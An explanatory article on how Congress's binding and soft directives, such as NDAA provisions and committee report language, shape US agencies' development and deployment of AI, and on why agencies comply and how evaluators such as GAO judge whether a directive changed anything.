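# Do soft legislative directives change how US agencies develop and deploy AI?

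## The ways Congress instructs agencies, from suggestion to command

Congress can pass a law that imposes a duty on a federal agency. It can also write a wish into a law, or put an instruction in the committee report that accompanies a bill, but these usually create no legal duty. A soft directive is an instruction or wish from Congress that no court or auditor can enforce as law. Congress has used both soft and binding directives on artificial intelligence (AI), so anyone who wants to know whether a particular line will change what an agency builds or buys first has to work out which kind it is.

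The Constitution sets the line between suggestion and command. Congress's words bind an agency as law only after the House and the Senate approve them in identical form and the President signs them, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Garvey and Stiff (2023), attorneys at Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, write in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* that most of the tools Congress uses outside that procedure can influence an agency but cannot compel it. A committee subpoena is one exception, but a committee's written instructions about how to run a programme generally are not.

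### Authorising a programme and paying for it

Congress authorises and funds most agency activity in two steps, each with its own set of committees. An authorisation is a provision of law that defines what the government may do, for example by creating an office or programme, setting policy, or restricting an activity. An appropriation lets an agency commit money and draw it from the Treasury. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, traces the formal split to the 1830s, when members complained that policy arguments were delaying appropriations bills. The House wrote the separation into its rules in 1837, and the Senate followed in 1850.

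Since the split between authorising and funding rests on the chambers' own rules, Congress can depart from it. When Congress funds something it never authorised, the appropriation generally supplies the authority too. An authorisation without an appropriation is less useful to an agency, because it gives permission but no new money. In September 2024 a House committee approved a version of the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing and data for AI work. That version would have authorised $430 million a year through fiscal 2030, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money (DLA Piper, 2024).

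The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, authorises spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages and authorised $883.7 billion but provided none of it. The money comes from appropriations acts, which different committees write.

Even so, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened inside the NDAA, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The main reason is that the NDAA reliably passes. Fiscal 2026 was the 65th year in a row with a defence authorisation, so members try to attach bills that might never get a vote on their own. The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December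 2026 and not yet law, includes a water-projects act and a forestry act. Some proposed additions are rejected. The negotiators for fiscal 2026 left out the GAIN AI Act, which, as MeriTalk reported, would have required American chipmakers to sell to US-based companies before selling abroad.

The choice of bill also affects which subjects the directives cover. Most of the AI text in the fiscal 2026 act concerns the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and a few clauses concern the State Department and the Treasury.

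### One instruction from committee to agency

In Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, for example, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. This group of top officials is to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do most of the thinking work that people do.

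Senator Mike Rounds introduced the idea as a standalone bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), on 31 July 2025, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. By then the main committee drafting of that year's defence bill was over. Each year the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write separate versions of the bill and amend them in meetings called markups. The Senate committee approved its version 26 to 1 in closed session on 9 July, and the House committee approved its version 55 to 2 after a markup that opened on 15 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026).

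Each committee files a report with its bill. The report explains the bill section by section and then adds what the committees call items of special interest. Some of these only record an opinion or a worry. Others direct a named official to do something by a certain date. Instructions to agencies that appear in the report but not in the bill are called report language. Members do not debate or amend the report on the floor, so only one committee may have considered a given sentence in it.

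The House passed its version on 10 September, 231 to 196, and the Senate passed its own on 9 October, 77 to 20. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law, so a conference committee drawn from both traditionally reconciles the two versions. For fiscal 2026, as for 2022, 2023 and 2025, the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees instead negotiated the compromise and placed it inside an unrelated Senate bill. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) highlighted the new steering committee as soon as the compromise came out in early December.

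The negotiated text keeps Rounds's deadline of 1 April 2026 and most of his opening sentence, but it changes the subject to "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" and drops AGI from the panel's name. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the NDAA defined AGI as AI that could equal or surpass people at most kinds of mental work. The final text uses the term several times without defining it, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what it covers.

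The House and Senate negotiators also published a joint explanatory statement, in which they explain the final bill and give agencies further instructions. (Strictly, the name belongs to a conference committee's document. When there is no conference, Congress gives the substitute statement the same effect.) The statement for fiscal 2026 appeared in the Congressional Record on 10 December. NDAA statements also list the provisions that negotiators dropped, so readers can find out what happened to a clause that was in an earlier version but not in the final bill.

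In appropriations, much of the earlier report language survives this stage. *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) quotes the fiscal 2023 agriculture statement, in which the negotiators gave the House committee's report the same weight as their own statement wherever the two did not conflict. An agency that reads only the negotiators' statement can therefore miss instructions that still apply.

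The House passed the compromise defence bill 312 to 112 on 10 December 2025, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on 17 December, and President Trump signed it the next day. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up the panel by 1 April 2026 and the panel to meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of 2027.

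### The instruments in order of legal force

If the negotiators had put the same panel in their explanatory statement, the Pentagon could have legally declined to create it. Congress often chooses between putting an instruction in the law and putting it in an accompanying document. Aherne describes members asking the appropriators for bill text and getting a version of it in the committee report instead.

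The table lists the instruments from weakest to strongest. Section numbers refer to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the act's clauses on these subjects. Two of the examples, on spyware and a command network, come from the cyber part of that summary.

| Instrument | What Congress does | Does it bind as law? | Example |
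|---|---|---|---|
| Hortatory language | Puts words in a statute that urge and do not require, such as "should", "is encouraged to" or "it is the sense of Congress" | No | Section 5304: the sense of Congress that commercial spyware needs "responsible procurement and application" |
| Report language | Writes instructions into a committee report or explanatory statement, outside the bill | No | House appropriators' fiscal 2021 report: the National Institute of Standards and Technology is to develop a voluntary framework for AI risk |
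| Report language given force by a statute | Adds a clause to the act that adopts a passage or table from the report | Yes, for the adopted part | Defence appropriations acts that make tables of added project money binding, AI research included |
| Mandated report | Tells an agency to send Congress a report, notice or briefing | Only if the duty sits in the statute | Section 1535: the steering committee's findings, due 31 January 2027 |
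| Statutory mandate | Places a duty on an agency by enacted law, usually with "shall" | Yes | Section 1533: a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models |
| Funding limit | Forbids spending on something, or withholds money until the agency meets a condition | Yes | Section 1509: limits on money for a joint command-and-control network until the Secretary supplies a framework for measuring progress |
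| Prohibition | Forbids an agency to buy, use or do something | Yes, subject to any waiver | Section 1532: no AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the Pentagon, with case-by-case waivers |

This order is only approximate, because all binding clauses have the same legal rank. A funding limit differs from a plain mandate in who has to act when the agency does nothing. If officials fail to do what a "shall" clause requires, someone in Congress has to notice and complain, but if they do not meet the condition on a funding limit, they cannot spend the money.

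The language of committee reports also ranges from suggestion to command. Aherne explains that appropriators write "supports", "encourages" or "urges" when they want to leave an agency room, and "directs", "instructs" or "shall" when they want something specific. In a single fiscal 2023 paragraph on blood donors, the House committee expected the Food and Drug Administration to finish reviewing a study, encouraged it to update its recommendations, and directed it to report within 180 days. None of these statements had the force of law. "Shall" has a different force in a committee report than in a statute, and people who quote provisions second-hand often lose track of which source they are quoting.

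A clause about the explanatory statement can mislead in the same way. In the fiscal 2023 spending act, Congress provided that the statement "shall have the same effect" as a conference committee's, which is not itself binding. Garvey and Stiff give two main cases in which report text carries legal consequences. In one, the act adopts the text by reference. In the other, the report divides an account's money among projects, and those figures become the baseline for laws that require an agency to notify Congress before it moves funds from one project to another.

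### Who reads the instruction

An instruction from Congress usually reaches an agency as a few sentences among hundreds of pages, which several offices read for different purposes. The legislative affairs office, which manages relations with Congress, typically logs the deadlines and chases the replies. Garvey and Stiff cite the observation that agencies "make special efforts to catalogue and track" report language that interprets unclear statutes. Lawyers in the general counsel's office separate legal duties and conditions on money from a committee's opinions. The budget office has reason to read the appropriators' reports most closely, because those reports also contain instructions for presenting next year's request. The programme office, which builds or buys the system, tends to get the instruction last and has to carry it out.

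Agencies sometimes know what report language will say before they receive it. The budget scholar Allen Schick, quoted by Aherne, wrote that committees sometimes negotiate the language with the affected agency. Outside groups also send in suggestions, and members file their own requests, usually in late winter or early spring. A programme manager may therefore have wanted a given sentence, or may have persuaded the committee to replace "directs" with "encourages".

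In section 1535, Congress itself named members of the steering committee, including the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief digital and AI officer, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The general counsel and the director of operational testing are not on the list, though the Secretary may add others.

### Whether it binds and whether anyone follows it

On the day a bill is signed, a lawyer can usually tell whether an instruction is legally binding by reading it and checking which document it is in. Finding out whether the agency follows it can take years. Agencies fail to follow binding instructions, and follow nonbinding ones, often enough that neither answer is a safe guide to the other.

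Directive report language is not legally binding, but officials generally regard it as a mandate and respond accordingly, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer on the NDAA. *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2019), also from the Service, reports that agencies monitor even "sense of Congress" clauses, which have no force of law, as an early signal that Congress may change the statute if agencies ignore them.

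A binding clause can require very little. Alongside the DeepSeek ban in section 1532, Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance that would restrict AI from other companies with ties to adversary nations. The Secretary is legally required to consider the guidance but can fully comply without issuing it.

An agency can also carry out a binding clause in a spirit its drafters did not intend. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models to include testing procedures and "compliance with ethical principles". Kraus compares this with the department's own AI strategy, which holds that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and suspects that the framework may turn out less safety-minded than the statute's wording suggests. Kraus made that forecast in February 2026, less than two months after the law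 was signed, but the same worry applies to most of the table. An agency can achieve paper compliance by producing the required document or body without changing how anyone builds, tests or uses the systems. A steering committee that meets every three months and files its report on time would meet every deadline in section 1535, even if no programme manager rewrites a test plan.

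## Why an agency may follow words that do not bind it

Scholars have proposed two reasons why officials might follow a soft directive even though it has no legal force. Officials may read it as information about what Congress knows or will enact next, or they may worry about what a congressional committee could do to them next year. Opposition from the president can outweigh either reason.

### Words as information

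The first explanation comes from *Soft Law* (Gersen and Posner, 2008), which uses the term for rules that a lawmaking body issues without the formal steps that would give them legal force, but that influence people anyway. Congressional resolutions are an example. Gersen and Posner argue that these resolutions influence agencies by showing what Congress wants, which helps an agency guess what Congress will later enact, and how Congress sees the facts.

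Suppose a programme manager reads that it is the sense of Congress that her department should test AI systems before using them. Nobody will punish her for skipping the tests. But if she thinks Congress is likely to make them mandatory within two years, she may build them in now, because adding them to a finished system would cost more. This fits the Congressional Research Service's observation that agencies monitor "sense of Congress" clauses as an early warning. The same expectation can also lead an agency to act against what Congress wants. An office that expects a ban on a supplier has a reason to sign a long contract before the ban arrives.

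An official deciding how much to trust a nonbinding directive can consider what it took to issue. Economists separate costly signals from cheap talk. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that an insincere sender would not want to make, while cheap talk requires none, so people can send it whether or not they mean it. A resolution that takes floor time and a recorded vote, or that angers an industry, is therefore better evidence of Congress's intentions than a sentence that one member's staff slipped into a report. Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want similar things. A committee and an air force that both want reliable flight software have little reason to mislead each other about it. If the committee mainly wants to look tough before an election, the air force should discount its words. Cheap talk conveys less as the two sides' interests diverge, so it is least informative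 in the disputes where Congress most needs officials to listen.

The other kind of information Gersen and Posner describe is Congress's view of the facts. In this epistemic version of the argument, an official may change her mind about a system because hundreds of legislators, who hear from constituents, inspectors and contractors, think something is wrong with it. The usual reason to trust a large group is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member is right 60% of the time and judges independently, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

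Members of Congress do not judge independently, though, because they hear the same witnesses and mostly vote with their parties. The problem is worse for a committee report, since a few staff may have written the sentence in question. The agency's engineers will often know more than the drafters about whether a particular model is reliable. The epistemic version is more convincing when the committee has heard something the agency has not, such as complaints from people who use the system.

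### The same appropriators every year

*Gridlock, Bureaucratic Control, and Nonstatutory Policymaking in Congress* (Bolton 2022) bases the second explanation on agencies' need to ask much the same people for money every year. Members of the appropriations committees tend to serve for a long time, and subcommittee chairs often return to the post after their party has been out of power. Their staff write most of the report text under the chair's direction, and neither the president nor the other chamber has to approve it. An agency that ignores the text faces the people who wrote it again the following year. They can demand large numbers of documents, call officials in for questioning, or give the agency less discretion in the next bill. Game theorists call this repeated play, in which people may deal fairly with someone they expect to meet many times, even if they would cheat a stranger once.

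Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, cite Allen Schick's similar view that agencies heed the reports to stay on good terms with the committees. They also give an early example from 1961, when Congress appropriated $500 million for a development programme in Latin America. The act itself barred loans at excessive interest rates, and the Senate committee added in its report that the appropriators should receive an account of the loans twice a year.

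In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let a chamber or even a single committee block an agency's decision without passing a law. Agencies have nonetheless continued to ask committees for approval before moving certain money within an account. Many evidently valued the committees' goodwill more than the right to stop asking.

Even the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews every agency's spending plans for the president, has to ask Congress for its own budget. In June 2026 its director, Russell Vought, appeared before House appropriators to discuss a request for $146.1 million, 13.3% above the year before, according to a transcript from the Environmental Protection Network (2026). Appropriators also write as though they expect agencies to comply. In the explanatory statement for the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial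 Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, negotiators wrote that the language of the House report "should be complied with" unless their own statement specifically contradicted it.

Bolton tested part of this explanation on the House and Senate appropriations committees' reports for fiscal years 1923 to 2019, a span of 49 Congresses. He counted the words in each report. Length is a crude measure, since a chair may pad a report with favours to win votes, so he also built an index of constraining terms, covering such things as required reports, deadlines and notifications. The parts of the index rise and fall together closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

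Bolton then measured how far each committee and the president disagreed. His simplest measure was whether the president's party controlled the chamber. He also used scores that place politicians on a left-right scale to measure the distance from the president to the subcommittee chair, or to the middle member of the full committee. For gridlock, he estimated the range of existing policies that Congress cannot change because someone who can block a bill, such as senators able to sustain a filibuster, would object to any change. A wider range means fewer laws can pass.

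Bolton's regressions compare the same chair of the same subcommittee under different conditions, so chairs who always write long reports do not drive the result. They also control for the size of the bill, trends over time and the ban on earmarks (money that members direct to particular local projects). When gridlock was high, committees that faced a president of the other party wrote longer reports with more constraints. When gridlock was low, Bolton found no clear link between this partisan division and the number of constraints.

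This result fits poorly with the idea that officials follow reports mainly as a sign of new statutes to come. If that were so, reports would be least persuasive when statutes are hardest to pass, which is when committees rely on them most. Repeated play explains the result better, because agencies need appropriations even when Congress can agree on little else. But gridlock can weaken this incentive too, because the committee loses a chance to rewrite the agency's account when Congress merely extends last year's funding.

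But Bolton measured what committees write, not what agencies did in response. Committees would perhaps not have kept writing instructions for a century if everyone ignored them, but members also have reasons to write for constituents and donors. More instructions could even mean that earlier ones had failed. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) warn more generally in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* that visible oversight may be heaviest where Congress has already failed to steer an agency.

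Bolton and Thrower's earlier work has the same limit. They measured agencies' discretion for fiscal years 1980 to 2013 by adjusting the money Congress gave each agency for the number of pages of instructions. Agencies got more discretion when Congress and the president were ideologically close. This is good evidence of how much freedom Congress grants, but it doesn't show how agencies use that freedom. Direct evidence of compliance requires tracing particular instructions to see what officials did.

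### What ignoring a directive costs

A small model makes the repeated-play argument easier to test against a real case. In the model, an official complies when the burden of complying is smaller than the expected penalty for ignoring the instruction. The expected penalty is the chance that the committee notices multiplied by the size of the penalty if it does.

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a committee report directs an office to have outsiders test an AI system before staff start using it. The testing would cost $2 million, counting staff time and delay. The official in charge thinks there is a 40% chance that the committee will notice if she skips it, and that the committee would then do $10 million of damage to her programme. Skipping the tests has an expected cost of $4 million, so she orders them. Each later row of the table changes one number from the first row.

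| Case | Cost of complying | Chance of notice | Penalty | Expected cost of ignoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 million | 40% | $10 million | $4 million | Comply |
| Testing is dearer | $5 million | 40% | $10 million | $4 million | Ignore |
| Committee rarely checks | $2 million | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | Ignore |
| Penalty is milder | $2 million | 40% | $4 million | $1.6 million | Ignore |

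If the other numbers stay at their starting values, she stops complying once testing costs more than $4 million, the chance of being noticed falls below 20%, or the penalty falls below $5 million. In the model, an instruction matters only through the expected penalty for ignoring it, so a committee may get a cheap briefing but not an expensive test programme, even if it uses the same verb to ask for both.

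The penalty also depends on how far ahead the official looks. Suppose the $10 million is the total of $2 million of trouble every year, with each year given 80% of the weight of the year before. A political appointee who expects to leave in two years counts only the first two payments, which come to $3.6 million. At a 40% chance of notice, his expected cost is $1.44 million, less than the tests cost, so he skips them. With these numbers, an official has to look at least four years ahead before complying is cheaper. Career staff, and appropriators who keep their seats for decades, therefore matter a great deal to Bolton's argument.

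The chance that Congress will notice an ignored instruction is probably the factor that varies most between instructions. *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, an article summarised by the political-science data site PoliSciData, draws on agencies' logs of letters from Congress in 2008 and 2009, as the Bush administration gave way to Obama's. Ideological conflict had a negligible effect on how much members contacted agencies, which depended mainly on their committee assignments and narrow district interests. Neglect of an instruction about AI testing is therefore less likely to be noticed. A member will call about a late grant to a local airport, but a weak test plan for a Pentagon model has no obvious district, so someone on the committee has to care about the subject itself.

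Officials may also want to do what the committee asks, or may carry out an instruction because the legislative affairs office has logged it and arguing would take longer than obeying. Nobody has measured how likely it is that ignoring a typical instruction will be noticed, or the penalty if it is. The model is most useful for identifying which factor a drafter could change. For example, a due date and a named recipient make a missing response easier to notice.

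It also shows why an agency may be tempted to comply only on paper. Suppose the office could write a thin report for $500,000 without any real testing, and the committee had a 10% chance of seeing through it. The expected penalty would be $1 million, bringing the expected cost to $1.5 million. That is less than the cost of ignoring the committee or the $2 million for real tests. Real tests would be cheaper than a thin report only if the committee's chance of recognising one were above 15%.

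### When the president wants something else

The official also works for the president, who can replace her boss, rewrite her department's policy and propose its budget. MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch*, notes that presidents can create policy by executive order before Congress can influence the agency, but that Congress built counterweights, such as concentrating control of spending bills in its appropriations committees.

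The survey by Clinton and colleagues gives the best picture of how officials see the contest between the White House and Congress. In 2007 and 2008, when a Democratic Congress faced President George W. Bush, they tried to reach every federal executive who ran or administered programmes. Of 6,690 people, 2,225 answered at least part of the survey, from 128 agencies and bureaus. Respondents rated how much influence the White House, congressional committees and others had over their agency's policy decisions. Clinton and colleagues subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's, which gave a scale from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House). They also asked how many committees actively oversaw the agency, and the most common answer was three or four.

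The more committees an executive reported, the more the balance of influence favored the White House. Across agencies, one step up the committee scale, such as from "1–2" to "3–4", was associated with a shift of 0.22 towards the president, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Going from no committees to nine or more is like moving from an agency where both branches have "a good bit" of influence to one where the president has "a good bit" and Congress has only "some". Among executives in the same agency, the shift was much smaller, about a tenth of a standard deviation per step.

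Because busy agencies might attract both committees and presidents, Clinton and colleagues allowed for the number of policy areas an agency handled and whether its work was on Bush's agenda, and the pattern held. They also found no sign that the number of committees grew where the White House was becoming more involved. But the agency-level estimate is only about twice its standard error, and the survey covers the perceptions of one set of officials under one president and did not ask about soft directives. Clinton and colleagues also caution that the result does not mean Congress is ineffectual.

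Committees may disagree, which would help explain why more overseers mean less control. For 25 of the 30 agencies that Clinton and colleagues could place on a left-right scale, at least one committee was to the left of the agency's career staff and at least one was to the right, so a committee pushing in either direction would face opposition from another. Committees may also fail to coordinate, or leave the work to one another. The data could not cleanly separate these explanations, though the number of committees predicted presidential influence and the spread of their views did not.

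In the model, compliance can break down when committees rely on each other to watch the agency. Two committees that each have an independent 40% chance of noticing noncompliance would together notice it 64% of the time. If each relaxes because the other is watching, and its own chance drops to 10%, together they would notice it only 19% of the time, just under the 20% at which the official stops complying.

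The official's choice can change if the president wants the system in use without delay. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Kraus quoted on the risks of moving too slowly, suggests what such a preference looks like. With a 50% chance that the White House finds out about the tests and a $6 million penalty if it does, the cost of complying rises by $3 million to $5 million, while ignoring the committee still costs $4 million. The official drops the tests, although nothing about the committee has changed. To reverse her decision, the committee would have to raise its chance of noticing above 50% or its penalty above $12.5 million. If the president wanted the tests too, the $3 million would instead be added to the cost of ignoring the committee, and the official would pay up to $7 million for them.

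A president can also weaken the committee's penalty. At a hearing in April 2026, Vought defended impoundment, the practice of refusing to spend money that Congress has appropriated. "Of course I believe in impoundments," he said, and he argued that the legal restrictions on them are unconstitutional (Government Executive, 2026). The administration was then asking Congress to cut non-defence spending by 10%. Appropriators usually threaten to cut an agency's budget, and that threat is weaker when the agency's own leaders want the cut. They may have to use other penalties, such as hearings or tighter conditions on programmes the president likes.

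Presidents paid most attention to Congress in the decades when it had the staff and money to watch the executive. Bolton and Thrower's *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), a study of presidential orders from 1905 to 2013, found that presidents issued more orders under divided government before the mid-1940s, when Congress lacked that capacity. Divided government had less effect once Congress had more capacity.

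Congress also cannot count on judges to enforce its spending decisions. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) explains that statutes send many claims for withheld federal money to the Court of Federal Claims, where relief can take years, and argues for enforcing appropriations law mainly through politics. If that is right, compliance with binding spending provisions, as with report language, depends partly on how likely a violation is to be noticed and how large the penalty would be. *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, after the November midterms, calls for writing the limits into the bills themselves.

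An official caught between a committee and a president can submit a thin report, which costs less than defying either. In the example, ignoring the committee costs her $4 million and running the tests costs $5 million. The thin report still costs $1.5 million, provided the White House does not object to a document that changes nothing.

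## How to tell whether a directive changed anything

Anyone judging whether a directive changed anything has to read the agency's report closely, because an official may have sent the committee a thin report instead of running real tests, counting on nobody to check. They also have to ask whether the agency would have acted without the instruction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, routinely does this kind of checking. Outsiders can copy most of its method, though they lack its access to agency files.

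### From the text to a grade

An evaluator starts by splitting the directive into separate duties. Section 1535, on the AI steering committee, contains at least four. The Pentagon could set up the committee on time but never publish the unclassified part of its report, and a single verdict on the whole section would hide that difference.

The next step is to find out when each duty falls due. Some duties have a deadline, while others fall due only after a particular event. For example, in a fiscal 2006 spending act, Congress gave the Pentagon 21 days to answer any question from the chairman of one House appropriations subcommittee, so the duty didn't apply until he asked one. Congress also writes duties with no date at all, and an agency can't be late in carrying those out.

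GAO staff check an agency's claims by interviewing officials, obtaining documents, searching agency databases or asking the agency's inspector general, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. An outsider can usually get published policies, budget requests, contract notices and hearing transcripts. These sources are sparse for military systems, and a lack of public evidence about a classified programme proves very little.

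Finally, the evaluator grades how far the effect reached. The table's last column uses an invented instruction from Congress to test AI systems before staff use them.

| Grade | What the agency did | Evidence to look for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document produced | Wrote the plan, report or policy statement | The document and its date | The department sends Congress a testing strategy |
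| Body or rule created | Set up an office or panel, or issued a rule that binds its own staff | A charter, a named head, staff and money; the signed rule | An internal rule requires a test before each launch |
| Practice changed | Staff or contractors began to build, buy, test or use things differently | Test records and contract terms from before and after | Programme offices run the tests, and some launches wait for the results |
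| Outcome changed | The result that Congress cared about improved | Figures for errors, accidents, cost or delay | Fewer faulty systems reach users |

These grades measure a directive's effect rather than the agency's compliance. In the fiscal 2005 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to issue guidance on managing contractors who support deployed forces. GAO found that two departmental instructions satisfied the requirement. The grade is still only "body or rule created", because new instructions do not show that any commander manages contractors differently.

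Agencies also don't move through the grades in order. In June 2026 GAO reported on how four agencies were handling a new requirement to hold strategic reviews, in which leaders check progress towards the agency's goals. Lori Atkinson of GAO, in Federal News Network's *The government needs to do more to measure agency performance* (2026), compared going two years without a review to "flying blind". The Departments of Homeland Security and the Treasury had written procedures that covered most of the requirements, while the State Department and the General Services Administration had none. None of the four had fully carried out the requirements, but three, including the General Services Administration, planned reviews for 2026. An evaluator who looked only for documents would have missed the General Services Administration's plans and given the Treasury too much credit.

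### A document with the right title

*Presidential Signing Statements* (Kepplinger, 2008), testimony by GAO's general counsel to a House subcommittee, describes a case of paper compliance. Congress had told the president to include separate budget documents for the cost of military contingency operations in his fiscal 2007 request. The Pentagon submitted a separate document with figures for the Balkans and Guantanamo Bay but none for Iraq or Afghanistan, where the United States was at war.

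Anyone checking only whether the deliverable existed would have marked it complete, but GAO reviewed its contents and found that the Pentagon had not carried out the provision as written.

That case was easy because the omission was so large. It is harder to judge an agency that does everything the text requires and changes little. The evaluator then has to know why Congress wanted the document or body, and the committee report is often the best place to find out, whatever its legal force.

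### GAO's count of 66 provisions

GAO's *Security Cooperation Workforce* (August 2026) is a good example of the whole procedure, although it isn't about AI. It covers the military and civilian staff who train and equip partner countries' forces and oversee arms sales to them. In the fiscal 2024 NDAA, Congress added detailed instructions on how the Pentagon should hire, train, certify and track these staff, and ordered GAO to evaluate the result.

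GAO's analysts broke the text into 66 provisions. They left out headings and anything not addressed to the Pentagon, and they did not count an introductory phrase separately from the requirements under it. Two analysts then went through the agency's documents, compared notes and settled their differences. They also interviewed the officials in charge. GAO used three ratings:

- "Complete" meant that the agency had acted on the provision and no significant steps remained.
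- "In progress" meant that GAO had received some evidence of action.
- "Not started" meant that the agency had taken no action by May 2026.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs most of this work, had divided the provisions among five teams.

| Team | Provisions | Complete | In progress | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital Initiative | 36 | 23 | 11 | 2 |
| Office of the President, Defense Security Cooperation University | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
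| Young Institute (research) | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Defense Security Cooperation Service | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Foreign Military Sales Center of Excellence | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 46 | 15 | 5 |

So the agency had completed 70% of the provisions about two and a half years after the act became law. Two of the five that it had not started concern career paths and a way to match certified staff to key posts. The other three concern a policy for administering research grants. The agency expects to finish everything in fiscal 2028. It is not late by the terms of the act, because Congress set no general deadline. (It did set dates for a report on the workforce, every two years, and for staffing documents, twice a year.)

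GAO said it was not giving a legal opinion on whether the Pentagon had complied. Its 66 provisions include permissions and definitions as well as orders. The 70% therefore measures how much work the agency has finished. An evaluator who wants to know whether the finished provisions changed anything has to grade them again.

The results are uneven. Under one completed provision, practice changed modestly. By October 2025, the agency had identified and coded 19,379 jobs as part of this workforce. Offices across the Pentagon now report data on these positions every quarter, and officials told GAO that the data had helped them find vacancies and errors.

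The Foreign Military Sales Center of Excellence scores four out of four because the Pentagon designated a university to host it, approved a concept, issued a charter and reorganised the centre within the university. Yet about five of its 15 positions had been vacant, and GAO reported that the shortfalls left it with "minimal capability" to write courses, teach them and do research. A reader who saw only the rating "complete" would picture a working school, but its grade is "body created". The vacancies may not have been intentional. Officials partly blamed the federal hiring freeze that the president imposed in January 2025, and by March 2026 they were choosing candidates for the five jobs.

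Nobody can yet grade the outcomes, because Congress required performance measures for only one of the five teams, the Human Capital Initiative, and that provision is still in progress.

In fiscal 2025, GAO spent 96% of its audit resources on work that Congress had requested or mandated, sometimes through committee reports. The directives it has graded are therefore mostly ones that somebody in Congress cared enough about to have checked, and agencies may try harder to follow those.

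### Would the agency have done it anyway?

The Young Institute opened in June 2023 and has completed six of its nine provisions. The fiscal 2024 act became law that December, so it cannot have created the institute, although the agency later gave the institute some of the act's duties.

The main mistake in judging a directive is to assume it caused whatever the agency did next. The agency may already have planned the step, and the committee may have written that plan down as an instruction. This is more likely because agencies sometimes negotiate report language with the committees, as Section 1 described. Or the president may have ordered the same thing, so the official had two reasons to act and the result doesn't show how much the directive mattered. The evaluator needs to know what the agency would have done without the directive. No one can observe this counterfactual, but there are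 several ways to estimate it.

#### Timing

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If the agency's plan, budget request or job advertisement came before the first draft of the directive, the directive probably did not cause it. The date of the president's signature is too late for this comparison, because an agency that reads a committee's text in July may act on it before the bill passes in December. Even the Young Institute's opening could have been a response to an early draft, because committees often write defence bills in late spring and summer. The agency's earlier steps may also have been responses to an older directive. Congress first ordered a development programme for this workforce in the fiscal 2017 NDAA, and the Pentagon set up its training university in 2019.

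The evidence that a directive worked is better when an agency suddenly acts after long inaction. In 2011 Congress required a public inventory of all federal programmes, updated every year. Ten years later there was still no full inventory. Congress expanded the requirement in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, set a January 2025 deadline and told GAO to review progress. The Office of Management and Budget published an inventory of more than 2,000 financial assistance programmes in February 2024. In January 2025 it added 174 tax expenditures (tax breaks that work much like spending), which GAO had been asking it to include since 2014.

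The budget office had ten years to publish a full list and did not, so the 2021 act very likely made a difference. We can't tell which part of the act was responsible, because the deadline, the added detail and the promise of GAO reviews all arrived together. The inventory was still incomplete when GAO examined it in September 2024.

#### Comparison

Evaluators can use agencies that a directive does not cover to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress tells defence agencies to have outsiders test new AI systems and says nothing to civilian agencies. Over two years, the share of new systems tested this way rises from 20% to 60% in defence agencies and from 25% to 50% in civilian agencies. Because testing rose by 25 percentage points in civilian agencies without a directive, 15 points is a fairer estimate of the directive's effect than the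 full 40-point rise in defence agencies.

This calculation, called a difference in differences, is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the directive. The 15-point estimate is too high if defence agencies would have increased testing faster anyway, because a faulty weapon does more harm than a faulty chatbot. It is too low if civilian agencies tested more because they expected Congress to cover them next, as the information theory of soft directives predicts.

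Many Pentagon directives cover the whole department, which leaves no obvious comparison group. An evaluator can sometimes compare offices, systems or contracts just inside a directive's scope with those just outside it, such as contracts slightly above and below a spending threshold.

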